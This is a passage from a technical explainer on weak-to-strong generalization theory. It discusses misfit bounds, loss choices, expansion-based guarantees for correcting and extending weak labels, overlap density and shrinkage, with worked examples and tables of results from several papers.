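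$$\mathbb{E}[(s-f)^2] \le \mathbb{E}[(t-f)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(s-t)^2] + 2\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(s-f)^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(s-m)^2]}.$$

The last term is small when the student is close to its posterior mean teacher, and this closeness replaces convexity as the condition for improvement. Xu and colleagues show that the older squared-loss theorem fits the same framework, because convexity and realizability keep that term from increasing the student's error.

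The guarantee covers the student's average gain over its possible teachers, so a student can still be inaccurate or do worse than its own teacher. In the earlier example, two equally likely teachers predict 11 and 15. Suppose both lead to a student that predicts 13, so the misfit, measured as squared error, is 4 with either teacher. If the correct value is 10, the teachers' average squared error is 13 and the student's is 9, a gain of 4. If the correct value is 100, the average gain is still 4, although the student is off by 87. If the correct value is 11, the average gain is again 4, but the first teacher was exactly right and its student is worse.

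When the student matches m, the whole gain comes from variation between teachers, and any error the teachers share remains. The guarantee also applies only on average over teachers. A gain requires the student to lose some information about its teacher. If each student copies its teacher exactly, only one teacher could have produced that student, so m is that teacher and the gain is zero.

The same approach works for KL divergence. When the error is KL(f‖s), it uses the average that reverse training produced earlier, in which teacher probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 average to 0.75. Xu and colleagues also prove a version for ordinary training, but it bounds KL(s‖f), with the truth second. That error is infinite when the truth puts all its probability on one answer and the student does not, so the bound is not useful on benchmarks with definite answers.

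### Why a large student can approach the average

Xu and colleagues analysed a regression problem to show that a student can come close to m without copying its teacher. The teacher is a linear function with d random weights, each with variance B. The student has a layer of fixed random features and trains only its final layer, with a small penalty on large weights. It trains on n < d weak labels. They let n and d grow with n/d approaching a constant γ, and let the number of student features grow faster. The misfit then approaches B(1 − γ), and the leftover term approaches zero.

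With 1,000 teacher weights, 600 labels and B = 1, the misfit is about 0.4. The labels determine the teacher's weights in 600 directions but not in the other 400. In those 400, the student predicts roughly zero, which is the average over all the teachers that would have given the same labels. Any particular teacher has nonzero weights there, so the student's predictions still differ from that teacher's.

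This makes the idea concrete, but in a favorable setting. Under the theorem's assumptions, the total size of the average teacher's weights stays bounded while the random part grows with d, so in the limit almost everything the teacher predicts is random variation. The student gains because it has too few labels to learn all of that variation. As n approaches d, it learns more of it, and the gain shrinks to zero.

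A larger student doesn't necessarily gain more, either. In this example, a larger student gets closer to m, but its misfit also falls towards the limit of B(1 − γ). Xu and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned whole language models on Amazon Polarity, a dataset of product reviews. With a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher, the 7-billion-parameter student had a lower loss than the 14-billion-parameter one.

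They also trained several teachers on separate samples of the data and combined their predictions, as a rough substitute for the posterior mean teacher. Students that learned from the combined labels had a lower test loss than students with a single teacher, mainly because their variance was lower. But bias was by far the larger part of the students' loss, and bigger students had a lower loss mainly because their bias was lower, which variation between teachers cannot explain. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller account will probably need to include how pretraining shapes the student, which their theory leaves out.

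### Choosing a loss in practice

Xu and colleagues also tested reverse cross-entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is −s ln t − (1 − s) ln(1 − t). It differs from the reverse KL divergence only by the student's entropy, which measures how uncertain its predictions are. Without that term the loss is linear in s, so it is lowest when the student puts all its probability on the teacher's preferred answer, however slight the preference.

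This makes reverse cross-entropy insensitive to the teacher's confidence. Xu and colleagues tested this by pulling all the weak labels towards 0.5, in the most extreme case turning a label of 0.9 into 0.5004. Students trained with reverse cross-entropy kept a high accuracy, while those trained with ordinary cross-entropy quickly got worse. This insensitivity does not protect the student from wrong labels, because a barely wrong label and a confidently wrong one both push it towards the same wrong answer.

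With unaltered weak labels, the results depended on the task. These are the students' test accuracies on two sets of preference data, one about harmlessness and one about helpfulness:

| Teacher → student | Harmlessness, ordinary | Harmlessness, reverse | Helpfulness, ordinary | Helpfulness, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 → Medium | 93.05 | 93.00 | 66.15 | 66.44 |
| GPT-2 → Large | 93.88 | 94.55 | 67.69 | 67.97 |
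| GPT-2 Medium → Large | 95.47 | 95.40 | 67.93 | 68.13 |
| Qwen 1.8B → 7B | 96.45 | 95.93 | 68.45 | 69.08 |
| Qwen 1.8B → 14B | 96.03 | 94.93 | 66.03 | 67.45 |
| Qwen 7B → 14B | 96.48 | 95.75 | 67.90 | 69.13 |

Reverse cross-entropy was worse for five of the six pairs on harmlessness and better for all six on helpfulness. That would fit the theory if the teachers' predictions were less confident on helpfulness, where accuracy was much lower. A combined loss, which uses the reverse form only where the teacher's confidence is low, beat ordinary cross-entropy in all 12 comparisons, by 0.03 to 3.17 points. However, Xu and colleagues reported the best of four settings for the combined loss, which gave it an advantage.

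*On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of losses. An f-divergence applies a convex function to the ratio of two probabilities and averages the result. Examples include both directions of KL, their sum (the Jeffreys divergence) and the squared Hellinger distance, which compares square roots of probabilities. The experiments used GPT-2 models on the same kinds of preference data. When the teacher's labels were left unchanged, most of the losses performed about as well as cross-entropy, and reverse KL and Jeffreys were the most likely to beat it.

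Yao and colleagues then corrupted some of the weak labels by replacing a probability y with 1 − y. With 10% to 40% of the labels flipped, the Hellinger distance was the most robust. With half of them flipped, it beat cross-entropy 59.7% to 51.1% on helpfulness for one pair of models, but the same pair scored only about 31% and 33% on harmlessness, far below chance. Labels no longer indicate the right answer when half of them are flipped, so differences between losses in that setting are poor evidence for any of them.

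### What happens when the student fits its teacher closely

Changing the loss does not remove the basic problem of copying. For all these f-divergences, Yao and colleagues proved that the student's true error and the teacher's can differ by at most an amount of order √misfit. The earlier *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* had proved this for KL divergence:

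$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,s) - \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,t)\,\Big| \;\le\; C\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,s)},$$

where C is a positive constant. The bound needs neither convexity nor realizability. It limits how much better the student can be than its teacher, and also how much worse. Cutting the misfit to a quarter halves the largest possible difference, and an unconstrained student whose misfit goes to zero ends up with its teacher's error.

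This doesn't contradict the misfit theorems. A student whose class excludes some of the teacher's mistakes cannot bring the misfit to zero, however long it trains. The theorems don't guarantee this limit for a large model whose weights can all change, so early stopping or another form of regularization may be needed to keep the misfit above zero.

A close fit also passes on the teacher's calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%. In the same 2025 paper on capabilities and limitations, Yao and colleagues measured calibration error on a scale from 0 to 2 and proved that the student's and the teacher's can differ by at most

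$$2\sqrt{1-\exp\!\big(-\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,s)\big)}.$$

The largest possible difference is about 0.2 when the misfit is 0.01 and about 0.62 when it is 0.1. A student that closely imitates an overconfident teacher will therefore be overconfident too, but the bound quickly becomes loose as the misfit grows.

In Yao and colleagues' experiments on harmlessness data, with GPT-2 models and with Pythia models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, students became more accurate as their teachers got larger. But larger students tended to have larger calibration errors, and as the teacher grew, a student's calibration error first fell and then rose. They suggest that this reflects a trade-off between the teacher's calibration and its disagreement with the student. The bound is compatible with that pattern but does not predict it.

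## When can a student correct wrong labels and fill in missing ones?

The misfit theorems assume that the teacher labels every input. Real teachers often leave some unlabelled, either because none of their rules applies or because their low-confidence labels were discarded. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved error bounds for classifiers that learn from such incomplete labels. They distinguish pseudolabel correction, where the student is more accurate than the weak labels on inputs the teacher labelled, from coverage expansion, where the student does well on inputs the teacher left unlabelled.

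Both effects depend on the student treating similar inputs alike. Suppose it always gives the same answer to a film review and its paraphrases. If the teacher mislabels the review but labels four paraphrases correctly, the student can copy the mistake only by getting the paraphrases wrong too. That would raise its training loss, so training favours the correct answer.

### A teacher with two rules

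Lang and colleagues use the running example of a teacher that labels film reviews by counting two words. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and gives no label otherwise. On the IMDb dataset, this teacher labels only about 6% of reviews, and some of those wrongly. For example, it gives a positive label to a review that calls the film "an incredible burden".

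Lang and colleagues trained two students on these labels. The bag-of-words student sees only how often each word occurs. The other is a linear classifier on the frozen features of SentenceBERT, a pretrained text model. These are their test accuracies in percent, with the SentenceBERT figures averaged over five training runs:

| Model | Labelled negative | Labelled positive | Unlabelled negative | Unlabelled positive | All reviews |
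|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 89.5 | 67.1 | – | – | – |
| Bag-of-words student | 89.5 | 67.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.1 |
| SentenceBERT student | 95.5 | 69.1 | 85.8 | 74.9 | 81.8 |

The bag-of-words student learned only the teacher's rules, so it matched the teacher exactly on the labelled reviews and classified every other review as negative. The SentenceBERT student cut the error on labelled negative reviews by more than half and classified most of the unlabelled reviews correctly.

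When trained on correct labels, the bag-of-words student reached 84.9% and the SentenceBERT student 89.4%. So the bag-of-words class contains good classifiers, but training on the weak labels didn't favor them over a copy of the teacher.

### Why earlier bounds missed both effects

Training on labels from hand-written rules is known as programmatic weak supervision, and it had a body of theory before 2024. Lang and colleagues examine a bound that Fu and colleagues published in 2020. Suppose that positive and negative reviews are equally common, and that the teacher labels the same proportion of each and errs at the same rate α on both. Even in its most favourable form, the bound then becomes

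$$\text{student error} \;\le\; 4\alpha(1-\alpha)\,P(S) + P(T),$$

where S is the set of inputs that the teacher labels and T is the set that it leaves unlabelled.

The bound adds up, over the two classes, the differences between the true label and the class probabilities that the teacher's output implies. When the teacher's label is right, the true class gets probability 1 − α instead of 1 and the other class gets α instead of 0, so the total difference is 2α. When the label is wrong, the total is 2(1 − α). The average over the teacher's labels is 4α(1 − α). For an unlabelled input, both classes get ½, so the total is 1.

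If the teacher labels 6% of the inputs and gets 20% of those wrong, the bound is about 0.98, whereas random guessing would have an error of 0.5. On the labelled inputs alone, the bound is 0.64, more than three times the teacher's error. It exceeds the teacher's error rate α whenever α is below ¾, so it cannot show pseudolabel correction for any useful teacher. It also counts every unlabelled input as a mistake, so it cannot show coverage expansion. The formula does not depend on the student, so the bound is the same for the bag-of-words student and the SentenceBERT one.

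Theories of learning from noisy labels also fit this case poorly, because they usually treat wrong labels as random flips, but this teacher gives the same review the same label every time.

### How neighbours prevent copying

Suppose the teacher has labelled 100 positive reviews, 80 of them correctly. The reviews form 20 groups of five paraphrases, with one wrong label in each group, and the student gives every review in a group the same answer.

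If the student gets m groups wrong, it disagrees with the teacher on four reviews in each of those groups and on one review in each of the others. The total is 4m + (20 − m) = 20 + 3m disagreements. This is smallest when m is 0, so the student fits the weak labels best by labeling every group correctly.

If the 20 wrong labels instead fill four whole groups, and the other 16 groups are entirely correct, the student can copy the teacher perfectly, including all 20 errors. The teacher's error rate hasn't changed, but the wrong labels no longer have correct ones near them.

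Lang and colleagues use three definitions to make this precise.

The **neighbourhood** N(x) is the set of inputs that count as similar to x. It could be the fluent paraphrases of a text, or all inputs within a certain distance of x in some representation. Neighbourhoods must be symmetric, so if x′ is in N(x), then x is in N(x′). For a set of inputs U, N(U) is the union of the neighbourhoods of the inputs in U.

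**Robustness** describes how consistently the student s treats neighbours. Let

$$r(s,x) = P\big(s(x')\neq s(x)\,\big|\,x'\in N(x)\big)$$

be the probability that a random neighbour of x gets a different answer from x. The student is η-robust at x if r(s, x) is at most η. When η is 0, every neighbour gets the same answer, and the student is adversarially robust at x, because even an adversary who chose the neighbour could not change the answer.

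**Expansion** describes how well two sets of inputs are connected. The pair (A, B) has (c, q)-expansion if every subset U of B that makes up more than a fraction q of B satisfies

$$P\big(N(U)\,\big|\,A\big) > c\,P\big(U\,\big|\,B\big).$$

With c = 0.5, for example, a subset that makes up 40% of B must have neighbours that make up more than 20% of A. The number q allows small subsets to be exceptions.

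In the 20 groups with one wrong label each, let A be the wrongly labelled reviews and B the correctly labelled ones. The correctly labelled reviews from any ten groups make up half of B, and their neighbours in A make up half of A, so c is effectively 1. When the wrong labels fill whole groups, no review in B has a neighbour in A, so c is 0.

The theorems require expansion only for sets that some student in the class could produce, such as the inputs that the student classifies both correctly and robustly. This is weaker than requiring every subset to expand, and it also makes it possible to estimate c from a finite sample.

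### The theorem on wrong labels

For a true class i, such as positive reviews, let Sᵢ be the inputs of that class that the teacher labelled. Sᵢ(good) contains those with correct labels, and Sᵢ(bad) contains those with wrong labels, which make up a fraction αᵢ of Sᵢ. As before, f is the truth, t the teacher and s the student. The misfit here is err(s, t | Sᵢ), the fraction of Sᵢ on which student and teacher disagree.

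The theorem has three conditions:

- The teacher is wrong on some of Sᵢ but on less than half of it, so 0 < αᵢ < ½.
- The sets of inputs in Sᵢ(good) that students in the class classify correctly and robustly satisfy (c, q)-expansion on the pair (Sᵢ(bad), Sᵢ(good)), with q < ¾(1 − 2αᵢ).
- The student either disagrees with the teacher or fails to be robust on at most (1 − αᵢ + 3cαᵢ)/4 of Sᵢ.

Then

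$$\mathrm{err}(s,f\,|\,S_i)\;\le\;\frac{2\alpha_i}{1-2\alpha_i}\,P(\text{not robust}\,|\,S_i)+\mathrm{err}(s,t\,|\,S_i)+\alpha_i\Big(1-\tfrac32 c\Big).$$

Without expansion, the student's error is bounded only by its disagreement with the teacher plus the teacher's own error, αᵢ. Expansion subtracts 1.5cαᵢ from this. The bound's remaining term is a penalty for non-robust inputs, those whose neighbours get different answers, and it grows with the teacher's error. Each percentage point of non-robust inputs adds 0.25 points to the bound if the teacher errs on 10% of inputs, and 2 points if it errs on a third.

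The proof is short for a student that is robust everywhere. Let g be the fraction of Sᵢ(good) that the student gets wrong and b the fraction of Sᵢ(bad) that it gets right. The student is right on a fraction 1 − g of the correctly labelled inputs, and by expansion the neighbours of these inputs make up at least a fraction c(1 − g) of the wrongly labelled ones. A robust student gives these neighbours the same answer, which is right because they belong to the same class. So b ≥ c(1 − g).

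The student disagrees with the teacher wherever it gets a correctly labelled input wrong or a wrongly labelled input right. Writing α for αᵢ, we have

$$\text{disagreement}\ge(1-\alpha)g+\alpha b,\qquad \text{true error}=(1-\alpha)g+\alpha(1-b).$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{disagreement}+\alpha-2\alpha b\;\le\;\text{disagreement}+\alpha-2\alpha c(1-g).$$

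The limit on disagreement keeps g at or below ¼, and replacing 1 − g with ¾ gives the factor 1 − 3c/2. The limit on q ensures that the set of inputs the student gets right is large enough for expansion to apply.

In this theorem a smaller disagreement gives a better guarantee, whereas in the misfit theorem a larger misfit means a larger gain. The example with 20 groups shows why the two are compatible. A student that treats paraphrases alike must disagree with its teacher at least 20 times, and if it disagrees exactly 20 times, every disagreement is a correction. Each group that it gets wrong adds three more disagreements. The misfit theorem describes students that disagree with their teacher as little as they can, while this one also covers students that disagree more than they have to.

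### Does the theorem predict correction on real reviews?

Lang and colleagues estimated each quantity for the SentenceBERT student, with paraphrases as neighbours. They left out the penalty for non-robust inputs. For positive reviews, the theorem then gives 0.29 + 0.33(1 − 1.5 × 0.497) ≈ 0.37. They also used a tighter version from before the final simplification, which for robust students is

$$\mathrm{err}(s,f\,|\,S_i)\le\frac{\mathrm{err}(s,t\,|\,S_i)-\alpha_i(2c'-1)}{1-2c'\alpha_i},\qquad c'=\frac{c}{1-\alpha_i+c\alpha_i}.$$

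| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Measured expansion, c | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Student's disagreement with teacher | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound from the theorem | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Bound from the tighter version | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's reported error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

For negative reviews, both bounds are below the teacher's error, and the student improved on its teacher. For positive reviews, the bound is above the teacher's error, so the theorem does not guarantee that the student will improve on its teacher, and the student's error was in fact slightly higher. Lang and colleagues conclude that their theory can be used to distinguish cases where correction occurs from cases where it does not.

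That result is promising, but it rests on two classes in one dataset, and the contrast between them is less clear than it looks. The paper describes the errors in the last row as the worst of five training runs. On average, the student was right on 69.1% of the labelled positive reviews and the teacher on 67.1%, so a typical student may have improved there too. The standard deviation between runs was 4.6 points, which is too large to be sure. The 0.04 error for negative reviews cannot be the worst of five runs if the average error is 4.5%, as the paper's accuracies imply.

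Leaving out the robustness penalty matters more. If the student were non-robust on just over 7% of the labelled negative reviews, the simple bound would no longer be below the teacher's error. The tighter bound would stay below it up to about 25%. For positive reviews, the student's disagreement of 0.29 is almost exactly the maximum the simple theorem allows, which leaves practically no room for non-robust inputs. The measured values of c also come from a heuristic search, which may have missed sets that expand less.

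### Inputs that the teacher left unlabelled

Suppose each of the 20 groups also has two unlabelled paraphrases, 40 in total, and the student disagrees with its teacher on 26 of the 100 labelled reviews. A student that gets m groups wrong has 20 + 3m disagreements, so this one gets two groups wrong. It therefore gets four of the 40 unlabelled reviews wrong, an error of 10%, although training used none of them.

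The general theorem follows the same reasoning. Let Tᵢ be the unlabelled inputs of class i. The student's robust mistakes in Tᵢ must expand to the correctly labelled inputs, and its robust correct answers in Tᵢ must expand to the wrongly labelled ones, both with the same c and q. The student must also satisfy

$$\mathrm{err}(s,t\,|\,S_i)+P(\text{not robust}\,|\,T_i)<c\,(1-q-\alpha_i).$$

Its error on the unlabelled inputs is then at most

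$$\Big(1+\frac{\alpha_i}{1-2\alpha_i}\Big)P(\text{not robust}\,|\,T_i)+\max\!\left(q,\;\frac{\mathrm{err}(s,t\,|\,S_i)-c\,\alpha_i}{c\,(1-2\alpha_i)}\right).$$

To see where the fraction comes from, take a robust student that gets a fraction p of Tᵢ wrong. Its mistakes have neighbours among the correctly labelled inputs, which it also gets wrong, and these cause disagreement with the teacher. Its correct answers have neighbours among the wrongly labelled inputs, which it gets right, and these cause disagreement too. Adding the two gives

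$$\text{disagreement}\;\ge\;(1-\alpha_i)\,c\,p+\alpha_i\,c\,(1-p),$$

and solving for p gives the fraction in the bound. If the mistakes make up no more than q of Tᵢ, they may not expand, but then the error is at most q anyway. The limit on disagreement rules out a student that gets nearly all the unlabelled inputs wrong.

Being near wrongly labelled inputs helps because it accounts for disagreements with the teacher that a good student cannot avoid. In the example, 20 of the 26 disagreements come from correcting the teacher. Lang and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that assumes only expansion to the correctly labelled inputs. This bound doesn't exclude the unavoidable disagreements, so it gives a maximum error of 0.26/0.8 = 32.5% instead of 10%.

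On the film reviews, the two kinds of expansion had quite different strengths, so Lang and colleagues used a version of the theorem with a separate constant for each:

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion to correctly labelled reviews | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion to wrongly labelled reviews | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Bound on error for unlabelled reviews | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Student's error, worst of five runs | 0.16 | 0.29 |

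Both bounds are below 0.5, the error rate of random guessing, even though the teacher labelled so few reviews. For positive reviews, the bound is also close to the student's actual error.

The guarantee for negative reviews, however, is sensitive to small changes, because an expansion of 0.16 makes the bound a ratio of two small numbers. With the rounded values in the tables, raising the student's disagreement from 0.12 to 0.13 would raise the bound from about 0.35 to 0.64. Even when q is 0, the condition on the student requires its disagreement plus its non-robust share to stay below 0.16 × 0.89 ≈ 0.142. With a disagreement of 0.12, only about 2% of the unlabelled negative reviews can be non-robust. The calculation again left out non-robust inputs.

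### What the theorem owes to co-training and self-training

The 10% in the example also follows from a formula that Blum and Mitchell proved for co-training, where the two models use different parts, or views, of each input. The formula assumes that the teacher's view and the student's are independent among inputs with the same true label. For a web page, this would mean that once we know the page's topic, the words on the page don't help us predict the words in the links pointing to it.

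To apply the expansion theorems, count two inputs as neighbours if they have the same student view. The student can't see any difference between neighbours, so it is automatically robust. Independence means that each student view is equally common among the correctly labelled, wrongly labelled and unlabelled inputs of a class. Any set that a student can produce therefore expands with c = 1 and q = 0. Both of Lang and colleagues' bounds (the first in its tighter version) then reduce to

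$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\frac{\text{disagreement}-\alpha_i}{1-2\alpha_i}.$$

With a teacher that is wrong on 20% of inputs and a disagreement of 26%, this gives 0.06/0.6 = 10%.

The teacher's mistakes may follow a perfectly regular pattern in its own view of the data, but the student has access only to the other view, where the mistakes look random. The student therefore cannot learn them, so its best strategy is to predict the true label.

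Complete independence is rare in real data. In 2004, Balcan, Blum and Yang replaced this assumption with an expansion condition but kept the two views. Lang and colleagues drop the views and allow for errors in the labels the student gets from the teacher.

Their closest predecessor is a 2020 analysis of self-training by Wei and colleagues, which also relied on expansion. Applying its main theorem to a teacher that abstains requires counting every missing label as a mistake, so the teacher must label at least two thirds of the inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the film-review teacher, which labels 6%.

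Even on labelled inputs, the two analyses require different kinds of expansion. Wei and colleagues require the student's mistakes on wrongly labelled inputs to have enough correctly labelled neighbours, with c above αᵢ/(1 − αᵢ). For positive reviews this threshold is 0.49, but Lang and colleagues measured a c of only 0.32. Their own theorem requires expansion in the other direction, from correct answers to wrongly labelled inputs, and requires only that c be above zero. They measured 0.50 for this c. In the co-training setting, the result of Wei and colleagues also applies only to a student whose disagreement with the teacher is as low as possible, so it would exclude the student with 26% disagreement.

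### Allowing some neighbours to get different answers

Adversarial robustness is a demanding assumption because a single paraphrase that changes the student's answer makes the original review non-robust. Ordinary neural networks rarely meet it. Lang and colleagues therefore extended both theorems to students whose answers stay the same for most neighbours of most inputs.

Suppose the student gives different answers to a random input and a random neighbour of it with probability γ. By Markov's inequality, the student fails to be η-robust on at most a fraction γ/η of inputs. For example, if γ is 2% and η is 20%, at most 10% of inputs have more than 20% of their neighbours answered differently. Every input could still have some neighbour that the student answers differently.

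In return, the connections between inputs must be stronger. For example, 90 reviews in U might all have the same neighbour in A, while ten of them each have one further neighbour of their own in A. If all reviews are equally common, this makes 100 equally weighted links to 11 reviews in A, but 90 of the links lead to the same review. If the student treats the other ten links inconsistently, its consistency on those 90 gives us information about only one review in A instead of 11.

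Robust expansion rules this out. It weights each pair of neighbours by the product of their probabilities. The smallest part of A that accounts for at least a fraction 1 − η of the total weight of A's links to U must then satisfy the expansion inequality. Both theorems hold as before with this change and with η-robustness in place of full robustness. A larger η makes the robustness condition on the student easier to satisfy but the expansion condition on the data harder.

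The values of c in the tables measure ordinary expansion, so they support the versions of the theorems that assume an adversarially robust student, which the SentenceBERT model probably isn't. They don't test the more realistic versions.

The theorems also don't show that training will find a suitable student. Lang and colleagues decided when to stop each run by measuring its fit to held-out weak labels, which required no correct labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* directly analyses training by gradient descent on data that mix signals of varying difficulty with noise. With plentiful data, its student corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse again if training continues too long.

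### Inputs with both easy and hard patterns

The expansion theorems do not specify what kind of data connects the cases a teacher can handle to those it cannot. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) propose in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* that the connection comes from inputs that contain both an easy pattern, which teacher and student can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use.

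In a film review, the easy pattern might be the word "horrible" and the hard pattern might be a dry description of people leaving the cinema. The teacher can reliably label reviews that contain "horrible". If some of those reviews also describe people leaving, the student can learn that such descriptions go with negative labels. It can then classify reviews that describe people leaving but don't contain "horrible".

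The student can't learn the hard pattern from reviews that contain only the easy one, and the labels on reviews that contain only the hard pattern are too unreliable to learn from. Learning the hard pattern therefore depends on the number of overlapping inputs, which contain both patterns, however large the rest of the dataset is. Shin and colleagues call the proportion of overlapping inputs in a dataset its overlap density.

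They adapted the theorem of Lang and colleagues to this setting by requiring expansion from correctly labelled overlapping inputs to wrongly labelled hard-only ones. Let ε₂ be the teacher's error on hard-only inputs. For a student that is robust on the overlapping inputs,

$$\text{error}_{\text{hard}}\;\le\;\text{disagreement}_{\text{hard}}+\varepsilon_2-2c\,\varepsilon_2\,\big(1-\text{disagreement}_{\text{overlap}}\big),$$

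where the last term counts only overlapping inputs that the teacher labelled correctly. Suppose the teacher is wrong on 40% of hard-only inputs. The student disagrees with it on 42% of them and on 5% of the correctly labelled overlapping ones, and c is 0.9. The student's error on hard-only inputs is then at most 0.42 + 0.4 − 0.684 = 13.6%.

This bound describes how the student's answers on one kind of input constrain its answers on another. It does not include the overlap density, but the density still matters because a student with only a few overlapping examples may never learn the hard pattern well enough to satisfy the conditions.

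#### Finding the overlapping inputs

Real data don't come divided into patterns, so Shin and colleagues devised a way to estimate which inputs overlap. It works in two steps:

1. Inputs on which the teacher has low confidence count as hard-only.
2. Each remaining input gets a score, which is the largest absolute inner product between its features and those of any hard-only input. High-scoring inputs count as overlapping and the rest as easy-only.

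A statistical method for finding abrupt changes in a series of numbers sets both cut-offs. The reasoning behind the second step is that overlapping inputs share the hard pattern with hard-only inputs, so they should resemble hard-only inputs more than easy-only inputs do.

Shin and colleagues prove that this works when the features follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions. Let h be the squared length of the average hard pattern. On average, an overlapping input's inner product with a hard-only input is then larger than an easy-only input's by h. With noise variance v and d features, the probability that a random pair comes out in the wrong order is at most

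$$\exp\!\left(-\min\!\left(\frac{3h^2}{16dv^2+18vh},\;\frac{h}{8v}\right)\right).$$

For h = 40 and v = 1, this is about 13% with 100 features but 75% with 1,000, so the guarantee becomes weak when there are many noisy features.

They also used the method to decide where to collect data. Given several sources, their algorithm samples each one once and estimates its overlap density. In every later round, it picks the source with the highest score, which is the estimated density plus an uncertainty bonus of √(2 log T/n), where T is the total number of rounds and n is the number of times it has sampled that source. If T is 50, a source with an estimated density of 0.6 after 20 samples scores about 1.23, while one with 0.4 after five samples scores about 1.65, so the algorithm samples the second source next. With K sources, the expected shortfall in density after t rounds, compared with always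 using the best source, is of order √(K log T/t).

#### What the overlap experiments found

Shin and colleagues tested the idea on 19 language datasets, using the same models as EleutherAI (Qwen1.5 0.5B teaching Llama 3 8B) and training only a final layer. They also used nine datasets from WRENCH, a benchmark for weak supervision. For these, the teacher was a program that combines several hand-written rules, and the student was a four-layer network. In all of these tests, they varied the proportion of detected overlapping inputs in the student's training data from 0 to 100%.

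Students generally became more accurate as the proportion of overlapping inputs rose, though the gain depended on the dataset. In some cases, the student did worse than its teacher because there were too few overlapping inputs or the detection was too noisy. In others, it roughly matched the teacher or did slightly better. In the best cases, it came close to a student trained on correct labels.

Cleaner labels, rather than overlap, could explain some of the improvement. The detection method sorts inputs partly by the teacher's confidence, so a training set with more overlapping inputs also has fewer low-confidence ones, whose labels are more likely to be wrong. The amount of data can also vary, because a dataset with few overlapping inputs yields only a small training set when the proportion of overlapping inputs is high.

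Shin and colleagues ran a synthetic experiment in which they knew exactly which inputs overlapped. They generated 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only training inputs and added overlapping ones five at a time. The teacher had no access to the hard features. As the number of overlapping inputs grew, the student improved most on hard-only test inputs, where the teacher did no better than chance. On easy-only inputs, the student started out worse than its teacher because the wrong labels on hard-only inputs disrupted its training, but it gradually caught up. This is good evidence that the mechanism can work, although the experiment built in the division into easy and hard patterns that the theory assumes.

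The data-selection algorithm also did well in a synthetic test with five clearly different sources. One source had an overlap density of 0.8 and the others had 0.2 or less. Choosing sources at random would give an average density of 0.26. The algorithm picked the best source more and more often and produced better students than random choice did.

For the language data, Shin and colleagues constructed two sources with overlap densities of 0.9 and 0.1. The algorithm beat random selection on the Amazon Polarity and DREAM datasets over 20 runs. However, they built the sources with their own detection method, so the test doesn't show how well the algorithm would find overlapping inputs in data collected by others. They also caution that the algorithm will not help on every dataset, since some contain very few overlapping inputs.

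## How can a student filter out its teacher's random errors?

A student can reduce its teacher's random error by making smaller predictions. Suppose the correct value of a coefficient is 1, and the teacher's estimate is right on average but has a variance of 0.5. If the student multiplies that estimate by 2/3, its estimate averages 2/3, which adds a squared bias of about 0.11, but the variance falls to (2/3)² × 0.5 ≈ 0.22. The expected squared error therefore drops from 0.5 to about 0.33.

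For a correct value β, a teacher variance v and a multiplier a, the student's expected error is

$$(1-a)^2\beta^2 + a^2 v,$$

which is smallest when a = β²/(β² + v). In the example that is 2/3, and any multiplier between 1/3 and 1 beats the teacher. The best multiplier depends on the size of the truth relative to the noise, however, and the student doesn't know either. If the correct value were 3, multiplying by 2/3 would raise the expected error to 1.22.

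As with the posterior mean teacher, the student improves only on average over possible teachers. If the teacher's estimate is equally likely to be 1.71 or 0.29, the student shrinks it to 1.14 or 0.20. The student's error is 0.02 in the first case and 0.65 in the second, while the teacher's is 0.5 in both.

### Two ways to shrink

Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. If the features are uncorrelated and one of them has an average square of q, the student's weight on it is q/(q + λ) times the teacher's. Early stopping has a similar effect. If the student's weights start at zero and follow the gradient for a time T, the weight on that feature reaches 1 − e^(−qT) times the teacher's. When q = 1, ridge regression with λ = 0.5 and early stopping at T ≈ 1.1 both give the student 2/3 of the teacher's weight.

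Both methods shrink weak features, those with a small average square, more than strong ones:

| Average square of feature | Multiplier, ridge with λ = 0.1 | Multiplier, stopping at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Ridge regression helps if the truth depends mainly on strong features. Suppose the teacher's random errors on the three features each add 0.05 to its error, for a total of 0.15. If the truth has an average square of 1 and uses only the strongest feature, the ridge student's error is 0.06. If the truth is the same size but uses only the weakest feature, the student removes most of it along with the noise, and its error is 0.88.

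### Correcting the teacher's regularization

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a teacher and a student that are both trained with ridge regression. The teacher fits a linear function of d equally strong features to n labels with noise variance σ², and d grows in proportion to both n and the student's number of labels. The best penalty for the teacher is then σ²d/n. Moniri and Hassani proved that if the teacher's penalty is at least this large, a student trained with ordinary ridge regression cannot outperform the teacher. If the penalty is smaller, the student can compensate by shrinking the weights further.

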